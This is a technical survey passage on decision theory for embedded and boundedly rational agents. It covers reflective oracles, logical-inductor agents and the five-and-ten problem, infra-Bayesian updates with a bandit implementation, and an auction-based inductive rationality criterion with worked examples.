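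Their solution gives programs access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above some number p. That program may itself consult the oracle, so it could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then do the opposite. To avoid a paradox, the oracle gives each answer with equal probability. The program then outputs each digit half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

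With such an oracle, the set of policies includes every computable policy and the best replies to mixtures of policies in the set. An agent can therefore have a grain of truth about others as sophisticated as itself. It may still act poorly, because it can avoid the actions that would correct its prior. Leike and colleagues prove that if agents use Thompson sampling instead, they converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any computable multi-agent environment. A program can approximate the oracle ever more closely, but nobody can tell when the approximation is good enough.

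*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) later applied this device to prediction. Wyeth and Hutter also discuss Self-AIXI, a 2023 design that is uncertain about its own policy. It predicts its own future behaviour, uses these predictions to estimate the value of each action, and looks only one step ahead. It therefore acts on estimated action values, much like Q-learning, but gets them from a Bayesian model.

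Meulemans and colleagues describe the most developed version, self-predicting agents that cooperate with their copies. Each of the agents' hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. With a reflective oracle, these agents have a grain of truth, meaning that they give the true universe a nonzero prior probability, and their forecasts converge to the truth even if the environment never returns to the same states.

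The prior also gives them a reason to expect other agents to be similar to them. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent, a universe with two unrelated agents of that kind takes about 2,000 bits to describe, but a universe with two copies takes only slightly more than 1,000. The prior gives simpler universes more weight, so the agent's own choices are evidence about what others will do.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that groups of such agents approach an equilibrium in which each acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs, though those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. Wyeth and Hutter add that agents with unlimited computing power may be a poor guide to how an agent would improve its own reasoning.

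### Choosing with a logical inductor

An agent that is part of its own environment may be able to predict its own actions. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill to show why this is a problem. If the agent is certain that it will take the ten, it assigns zero probability to taking the five, so calculating its expected utility given that it takes the five requires dividing by zero.

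A logical inductor, which sets probabilities through a market of traders, can be uncertain about an agent's choice even though the agent's code determines it. The agent could use the inductor to estimate its expected utility given each action, then take the action with the highest estimate. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether a logical inductor's beliefs about actions the agent doesn't take are reasonable. Garrabrant later showed that they need not be.

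Suppose that taking the five gives a utility of 0.5, taking the ten gives 1, and one trader starts with most of the market's wealth. The trader makes conditional bets, which the market cancels if the condition is false. Its bets set the expected utility at 0.5 given the five and at 0 given the ten, so the agent takes the five. The bets about the five were accurate and the market cancels the bets about the ten, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Traders who know that the ten is better can't profit from it, because the agent never takes the ten. The market satisfies the logical induction criterion, but the agent gives up half its possible utility forever.

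Readers pointed out that the utility of taking the ten follows from its definition, so a market that gave proven statements a probability of 1 would value it correctly. That doesn't help when the agent has to learn payoffs from experience. The wealthy trader is a worst case, and Garrabrant showed only that the failure can happen under the criterion, not that it is common. Demski nevertheless argued in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that agents should judge their options by conditional expectations, because anyone could win money from an agent whose expectations about untaken actions differed from its conditional expectations.

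The usual remedy is forced exploration, in which the agent takes any action whose market probability is below some small ε. Bets about the ten are then sometimes settled, so a trader that misprices it loses money. With ε at 1 per cent, the agent ends up taking the ten at least 99 per cent of the time and earns about 0.995 per decision instead of 0.5.

Exploration is dangerous if one of the actions is disastrous, but Garrabrant considers it a more serious problem that exploring an action differs from choosing it. Suppose the agent also receives $100 times the probability the market assigns to it taking the $5. Always taking the $5 would earn $105, while always taking the $10 would earn $10. But the market can't predict when the agent will explore, so taking the $5 as exploration doesn't change the forecast and earns $5 less than taking the $10. The agent therefore learns to take the $10. Value-based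 learners fail in the same way when a predictor tracks their policy, and here the predictor is the agent's own belief system.

Garrabrant's other obstacle is that an agent's reward can depend on what it would have done in circumstances that didn't arise. Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin toss before choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. On heads, it also receives $100 times the probability, as estimated by a powerful predictor, that it would have taken the $5 on tails. The best policy is to take the $10 on heads and the $5 on tails, which earns $110 or $5, an average of $57.50. But an agent that sees tails gains nothing by taking the $5, so it takes the $10 and earns $10 however the coin lands. Poker has the same structure, because what a player earns with a good hand depends on how they would have played a bad one.

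A Bayesian agent can solve this problem with updateless decision theory, which has it choose its whole policy from its prior, before it sees the coin. A logical inductor has no fixed prior to go back to, and Garrabrant knew of no way to combine updateless decision theory with logical induction.

### Infra-Bayesianism

In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020, a hypothesis can be a set of possibilities rather than a single probability distribution. For example, the hypothesis "this machine pays between 40 and 80 per cent of the time" doesn't say how likely each rate in that range is. The true environment only has to fall within the set, so the agent doesn't need an exact description of it among its hypotheses.

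Aryal and colleagues give the definitions for problems with finitely many outcomes. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a payoff function f at

λ · E(f) + b

where E is the average under μ. The lower expectation of f is the lowest of these values in the set. The agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation, so it maximises what it can count on in the worst case. Before any observations, λ is 1 and b is 0.

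The offset matters once the agent observes something. Suppose a bag contains one red ball and two others, either both black or both yellow, and the agent has no basis for giving either case a probability. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. Otherwise the agent learns only that the ball isn't yellow, guesses red or black, and wins 1 if the guess is right.

| Plan if the ball isn't yellow | Value if the others are black | Value if the others are yellow | Worst case |
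|---|---|---|---|
| Guess red | 1/3 | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 1/3 |
| Guess black | 2/3 | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 2/3 |

The best plan is to guess black. Suppose the agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it applied Bayes' rule separately to each case, red would have a probability of 1/3 in the first case and 1 in the second, and black would have 2/3 and 0. The lowest probabilities would then be 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent would abandon its plan and guess red.

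The infra-Bayesian update avoids this reversal. It removes the branches that the observation rules out, but adds their expected payoff to the offset:

b → b + λ · (expected payoff from the ruled-out branches)

In the second case, yellow had a probability of 2/3 and paid 1, so the offset becomes 2/3. Red has the remaining probability of 1/3. Guessing red is worth 1/3 in the first case and 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 in the second, and guessing black is worth 2/3 in both. These are the values in the table, so the agent keeps to its plan. In general, the update ends by rescaling the whole set, which doesn't affect the agent's choice. If the set has only one member, the result is Bayes' rule.

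Kosoy raised this update in reply to Demski's objection to agents with separate systems for beliefs and goals. The update depends on the utility function, so the two systems are no longer separate. In the bag example, if the payoff for a yellow ball were 0 instead of 1, both offsets would be 0, the worst cases would be 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and the agent would guess red. The evidence and the initial possibilities would be the same, but the different goal would change the result of the update. The update can also depend on the policy, since the payoff in a ruled-out branch may depend on what the agent would have done there.

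An agent needs this retained value in Garrabrant's coin problem, where tails matters because of what it contributes on heads. Kosoy has described such agents as a rigorous version of updateless decision theory. However, the update addresses only part of Demski's concern. It lets goals influence beliefs in one fixed way, which keeps later choices consistent with the original plan, but it doesn't help an agent decide which parts of its environment are worth predicting.

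### A working infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues' program is the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It stores only the extreme members of each set, which are enough to find the worst case. When they gave it a set with one member, it made exactly the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent on four problems, each with two slot machines.

In Aryal and colleagues' first test of worst-case choice, one machine paid between 30 and 70 per cent of the time and the other between 40 and 80 per cent, and the rates could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second machine, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4 per round. Its regret could reach 0.3 per round, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always played the first. But the Bayesian agents in the test were certain of particular rates from the start, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge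 that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second machine. The infra-Bayesian agent would never switch, however often the first machine did better.

In a second test, the agent could learn. One machine paid out 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In risky worlds, the agent also occasionally lost 1,000 on the better machine. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, but used ordinary probabilities for which machine was better. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always took the action with the highest expected reward.

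| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and no better than one with the right prior. When most worlds were safe, its caution increased its regret. Playing the worse machine in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret each round, so the agent's median regret of 39.6 means it did so 99 times, compared with once for the Bayesian, whose median was 0.4. Rare disasters, which the median leaves out, don't reverse the comparison. A Bayesian agent's regret in a risky world was about 960 at most, so if one world in a hundred is risky, these losses add less than 10 to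 its average regret.

The implementation therefore gives some support to the objection that worst-case choice is too cautious. How cautious the agent is depends on which possibilities are in the set, much as a Bayesian's behaviour depends on its prior. If the set included Leike's twins, which punish any departure from a policy, the infra-Bayesian agent would also never depart from it. Designers can limit the problem by giving ordinary probabilities to whatever they can estimate and taking the worst case only over the rest.

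On Newcomb's problem, the agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy tested. It already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so worst-case reasoning did not contribute to its success.

The program handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems without states, where the reward for each action comes immediately. It has therefore not been used to link actions to delayed rewards. Its regret still grows linearly with time. Aryal and colleagues plan to extend it to multi-step decisions.

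## An auction in which hypotheses bid to choose the action

In Garrabrant's example with the two bills, a trader could misprice the ten-dollar bill forever because the agent never took it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that avoids this failure. Each of its hypotheses recommends an action and promises a reward for it. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to earn, the agent has to try the recommended action, and the hypothesis loses influence if the reward is less than it promised.

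In each round the agent gets a list of options, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The list may differ each round. The agent tries to earn as much as possible in the current round and ignores how its choice affects later rounds. The theory is for agents with limited computing power, which can't work out everything that follows from what they know.

### Two requirements

In round t the agent picks an option, estimates that it will earn eₜ, and then receives rₜ. The requirement of no overestimation is that the average of eₜ − rₜ must not stay above zero in the long run:

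(1/T) · Σ (eₜ − rₜ) ≤ 0 in the limit as T → ∞

An agent could meet this requirement by always estimating zero, however badly it chose. The theory therefore adds a requirement called coverage. Let hₜ be the reward that hypothesis h promises in round t. The agent rejects h in any round where hₜ is higher than eₜ, and it tests h by taking the action h recommends. The record of h is the sum, over all its tests so far, of the reward received minus the reward promised:

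record of h = Σ (rₜ − hₜ)

The agent covers h if it rejects h only finitely many times, or if the record of h falls without bound over the rounds in which the agent rejects it. An agent could cover every hypothesis by always estimating 1, because no hypothesis can promise more, but it would then overestimate its reward unless it earned 1.

Together, the two requirements ensure that the agent's estimates are at least as high as the rewards promised by every reliable hypothesis, and that the rewards it receives are at least as high as its estimates. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent that meets both requirements a boundedly rational inductive agent.

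### The auction

One way to build such an agent is to give each hypothesis an amount of virtual money, its wealth, and hold an auction in every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that.
2. The agent takes the action that the highest bidder recommends, and adopts the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward the agent earned.
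4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

Hypotheses don't pay one another, as Holland's rules and Baum's agents do. Each one deals only with the auction.

Suppose an agent has three buttons. The left one always pays 0.6, the right one always pays 0.2, and the middle one pays 0.9 in every third round and otherwise nothing. The agent has three hypotheses:

- Steady recommends the left button and promises 0.6.
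- Boaster recommends the right button and promises 1.
- Specialist recommends the middle button and promises 0.9 in every third round and 0 in the others.

Each starts with a wealth of 1.5 and receives an allowance of 0.12/n in round n.

| Round | Boaster's bid | Steady's bid | Specialist's bid | Reward | Boaster's wealth afterwards | Wealth of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 1.62 |
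| 2 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 1.77 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 1.79 |

Boaster wins twice and has almost no money left after round 2, so from then on it has little more than its allowance to bid with. From round 3 the agent presses the best button every time and averages 0.7 per round, compared with the 0.6 that Steady alone would have earned. In an interview on the AXRP podcast (2023), Oesterheld counted this as an advantage over ordinary regret minimisation, which generally learns only which single expert is best. A hypothesis in the auction can bid on one rare kind of decision and stay out of the rest.

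The allowance gives Boaster another chance in round 44, when it has saved enough to bid 0.602. It gets back 0.2 and next wins in about round 1,220, and each later gap between wins is about 28 times as long as the one before. These tests are wasted on Boaster, but a good hypothesis that was unlucky in its early tests might need them.

The table also shows why the agent can't overestimate forever. Its winning bids add up to 4.82 and its rewards to 3.4, so the hypotheses have lost the difference of 1.42 to the auction. Since no hypothesis's balance can fall below zero, the total overestimation can't exceed the money the auction has given out. The auction meets the first requirement if the average amount it gives out per round shrinks to zero.

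To meet the coverage requirement, the auction must also give each hypothesis an allowance whose total grows without limit. A hypothesis that promises more than the winning bid and still loses must have less wealth than it promised, so it has already lost almost all its allowance in tests. If this keeps happening as the total allowance grows, the hypothesis's record must fall without limit.

### Why the hypotheses make promises

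The record contains only rewards the agent received, so nobody has to define what reward another action would have produced. A simpler rule would drop the promises and follow whichever hypothesis had the highest average reward. This is a version of the law of effect, which Oesterheld had earlier linked to evidential decision theory (EDT).

The simpler rule fails if the agent tests its hypotheses on different kinds of decision. Suppose each round offers a list of numbers, and the reward is the number the agent picks. One hypothesis always picks the highest number. Another picks the lowest number above 0.5 if there is one. If the agent tests the first on the list 0.2, 0.4 and the second on the list 0.6, 0.9, the first earns 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the worse hypothesis looks better. With promises, the first hypothesis bids 0.4 on the lower list and earns it, then outbids the second on the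 higher list by promising 0.9. A promise works as a baseline, like a critic's estimate of a state's value, except that each hypothesis supplies its own.

Choosing at random which hypothesis to test would also remove the bias, as random assignment does in a medical trial. But it requires random numbers that are independent of the decisions the agent faces.

### Betting on digits of π

Suppose one option pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and another pays 0.6 for certain. Standard Bayesian theory ignores the limits of computation, so it covers only an agent that calculates the digit and takes the better option. An agent that cannot do the calculation, and can predict the digit no better than a coin toss, should take the 0.6.

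An agent can learn to choose this way over a series of such bets. In round t, one option pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π and the other pays a stated amount xₜ. One hypothesis always recommends the stated amount and promises exactly xₜ. Because the payoff equals the promise, the hypothesis's record is always zero. The agent can therefore reject it only a finite number of times, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least xₜ.

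Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis earn 0.5 on average, so its record improves by about 0.01 per test. The agent must eventually stop rejecting it too, as well as those that promise 0.499 or 0.4999. The agent's estimates therefore approach at least 0.5 or xₜ, whichever is higher, and it has to earn that much on average. For example, if xₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.8, the agent must average at least 0.65. Always taking the digit would earn 0.5 and always taking the stated amount would earn 0.55, so the agent has to take the digit when xₜ is 0.3 and the stated amount when xₜ is 0.8, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

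The argument assumes that an agent with limited computing power cannot predict the digits. This appears to be true, but Oesterheld and colleagues know of no proof.

### An offer that depends on the agent's choice

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a safe option pays 0.5. A second option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option on this problem, and 0 if it doesn't. A Bayesian agent that knows all logical facts knows what its own program will choose. If it knows it will choose the safe option, the second option is worth 1, so it should choose that instead. But if it knows it will choose the second option, that option is worth 0, so it should choose the safe one. No deterministic agent can have correct beliefs in this problem and also choose the option it believes is worth more.

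The auction has no such difficulty. A hypothesis that recommends the safe option and promises a reward of 0.5 is always correct, so the agent must come to earn at least 0.5 on average. The other option yields 0 whenever the agent takes it. The agent therefore takes the safe option in nearly every round, and the reward of 1 it could supposedly have had is never recorded.

Regret does include that 1. Suppose a deterministic agent takes the second option in a fraction q of rounds, so that it earns (1 − q)/2 per round. With the payoffs held fixed, always taking the safe option would have earned 0.5 per round, and always taking the second would have earned 1 − q. The agent's regret against the better of these is at least 0.25 per round whatever q is. Regret is lowest when q is one half, but the agent then earns only 0.25 per round, half of what it would earn by always taking the safe option.

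### General guarantees

The argument about the safe option holds whenever some option gives a reward of at least Lₜ each time the agent takes it, provided that an efficient program can find the option and calculate Lₜ. The agent's long-run average reward is then at least the average of Lₜ. This theorem solves the problem of the two bills, because taking the ten always gives the same known reward. It also implies that nobody can keep extracting money from an agent that could refuse to deal, although the agent may lose some while it learns.

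A similar theorem covers options with random payoffs. If an option has an average payoff of μₜ and an efficient program can calculate μₜ, the agent eventually earns at least that much. The proof uses a hypothesis that promises slightly less than μₜ, as in the example of π. The theorem extends to payoffs that aren't random but look random to the agent, meaning that no program with the agent's computing power can pick out rounds whose payoffs differ on average from μₜ. Such a program selects the agent's test rounds, so the agent can't keep testing a good hypothesis in rounds with unusually low payoffs.

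For games between two of these agents, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a result that allows a much wider range of outcomes. In the cooperation game from earlier sections, a player can guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting, so the first theorem implies that each agent averages at least 0.2 per round. But two agents can meet both requirements while cooperating nearly all the time, which gives each of them 0.6 per round.

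The proof constructs such a pair. Both agents always estimate 0.5 and cooperate in, say, 90 per cent of rounds, which earns them more than 0.5 on average. In the remaining rounds, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.5 while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 then earns 0.2, so its record falls by 0.8 per test. The same method works for almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves.

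The construction has cooperation built in, so it proves that the criterion permits cooperation, not that learning leads to it. Oesterheld said on AXRP that an agent facing an exact copy of itself would learn to cooperate, because the copy always takes the same action. Cooperation breaks down if hypotheses in the two auctions can defect at different times, for example by tossing separate coins. In some informal experiments the agents generally learned to defect, though their hypotheses were simple and did not try to coordinate. No fuller implementation seems to have appeared since.

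### Newcomb's problem and the case against regret

If a predictor always foresees the agent's current choice in Newcomb's problem, taking only the opaque box always pays $1,000,000, so the agent learns to one-box by the theorem on guaranteed rewards. A hypothesis that recommends both boxes and promises $1,001,000 receives only $1,000 whenever the agent tests it. The agent's choice agrees with EDT, although the agent never calculates the conditional probabilities that EDT requires. Oesterheld and colleagues say they know of no formal account of how to assign those probabilities in such problems.

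The result depends on the predictor foreseeing the current choice. Suppose the opaque box instead contains a million dollars times the fraction of earlier rounds in which the agent one-boxed. Two-boxing then always pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in the current round, and a hypothesis that promises exactly the payoff from two-boxing is always accurate. The same theorem implies that the agent two-boxes in nearly every round, so its reward falls towards $1,000. Bell and colleagues' self-driving cars, which lose other drivers' respect as their careful style becomes known, would pose the same problem.

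An agent can have zero regret and still get a very low reward, as happened when Newcomb's predictor tracked the agent's policy. Oesterheld and colleagues give another example, in which the agent takes option A with probability p and option B otherwise. The reward is 0.25 + p/2 for A and always p/4 higher for B. Always taking A yields 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because B would have yielded 1. Always taking B yields only 0.25 and has no regret. A learner that minimises regret must therefore move to the policy with the lowest reward. If B gave the same reward as A, every policy would have zero regret, even though rewards would still range from 0.25 to 0.75.

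Oesterheld and colleagues also object to making rationality depend on randomness. Algorithms such as Exp3 can keep regret low against an adversary only if the adversary can't predict their random choices. The researchers concede that artificial agents can nearly always meet that condition in practice, but they find it odd that a theory of rational choice should fail when it isn't met. The example with A and B is a stronger objection, because the agent can randomise freely there and low regret still leads it to the worst policy. Policy regret would rank the two policies correctly, but it requires defining how the environment would have responded to a policy the agent never followed.

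### How long learning takes

Exp3 has a regret bound for any given number of rounds, whereas the auction's guarantees describe only the long run, which can be very far off. In the paper's example of a suitable allowance, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n · i²) in round n. The tenth hypothesis, starting with nothing, would need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save enough to bid 0.5.

An allowance of 1/(√n · i²) also meets the conditions and cuts the wait to about 660 rounds, but much more money goes to bad hypotheses. Over 10,000 rounds, the auction would hand out about 330 units instead of 16, while a perfect agent could earn at most 10,000. Oesterheld described the same trade-off on the AXRP podcast, saying that learning is slow if a good hypothesis gets its money late or if the agent tries too much nonsense along the way.

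Testing a hypothesis risks more than in logical induction, where a new trader can make tiny bets that barely move the prices. An agent can't take a tiny part of an action, so to test a hypothesis it has to do what the hypothesis recommends. It must also go on testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, however bad the results. The theory therefore offers no protection against traps, where one test can do lasting damage.

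The auction takes less computation than logical induction, which has to search for prices that balance every trader's orders. The auction only runs the hypotheses and finds the highest bid. It can start with a few hypotheses and add others gradually, so its running time grows only slightly faster than theirs. If the agent were as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could calculate the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. However, a list of all efficient programs may contain billions of useless ones before the first good one, and a program's allowance shrinks with the square of its place on the list.

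Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, obtain a definite rate by placing stronger requirements on the hypotheses. As in infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis allows a set of probability distributions, here one set for each option. One hypothesis must be correct, but an adversary may pick any distribution that hypothesis allows, so the setting can include opponents that predict the learner. Kosoy and Pathak measure regret against the best reward that someone who knew the correct hypothesis could guarantee.

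In the simplest version of their algorithm, the learner guesses a set of possible average outcomes for each option. It picks the option with the best worst case within those sets, repeats it for a block of rounds, and enlarges that option's set if the average outcome falls outside it. Regret grows roughly as T^(2/3). A refined version reduces this to √T, up to logarithmic factors, and runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem. It works when rewards and constraints are linear and meet some further conditions. Kosoy and Pathak show that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no fast algorithm for them is known or expected. The auction needs neither a correct hypothesis nor linear structure, but it has no comparable regret rate.

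### Rewards that arrive later

Because the auction settles after every round, it doesn't assign credit over time. The agent will take a blue box that gives a high reward now even if taking it lowers the rewards of the next thousand rounds. When experience comes in episodes, designers can treat a whole policy as one option and its total reward as the payoff, but the agent then learns nothing from events within an episode.

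Oesterheld suggested on AXRP that hypotheses could instead bid for the discounted sum of future rewards, paid out as the rewards arrived. This proposal lacks a full analysis. One difficulty is that a hypothesis with a good plan for the next hundred steps can't rely on winning all hundred auctions. A worse hypothesis may outbid it at step 50 and ruin the plan, so the better hypothesis has to bid less at the start.

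Selling whole sequences of actions in one auction would let a hypothesis finish its plan. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, an online comment by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel based on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, describes two problems that can remain. If owners never have to sell, a hypothesis that starts rich can buy long sequences of future actions cheaply and use the income to keep others out. Requiring owners to sell to anyone who offers more than they paid can let other bidders take the profits from the owners' good decisions.

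Suppose an action leads to a coin toss the next day and then to a reward of 15 for heads or 5 for tails. A sensible hypothesis would bid up to 10 for the right to take the action and collect the reward. But a second bidder, the hyena, can wait for the toss, then buy the right for just over 10 if the coin lands heads and leave the sensible hypothesis with the 5 if it lands tails. The right is then worth only about 7.5 to the sensible hypothesis, so an action with a guaranteed reward of 8 would win the first auction.

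If several hyenas competed, they would push the price after heads towards 15, and the first owner would get its full 10 on average. Without such competition, the owner could set a different resale price for each result of the toss. But it would then have to track every event that might change the value of its plan, even though it needed only the average to make a good decision. The comment suggests leaving that work to a separate prediction market, but warns that if the two markets are too closely connected, the agent may again stop exploring, as Garrabrant's did with the ten-dollar bill.
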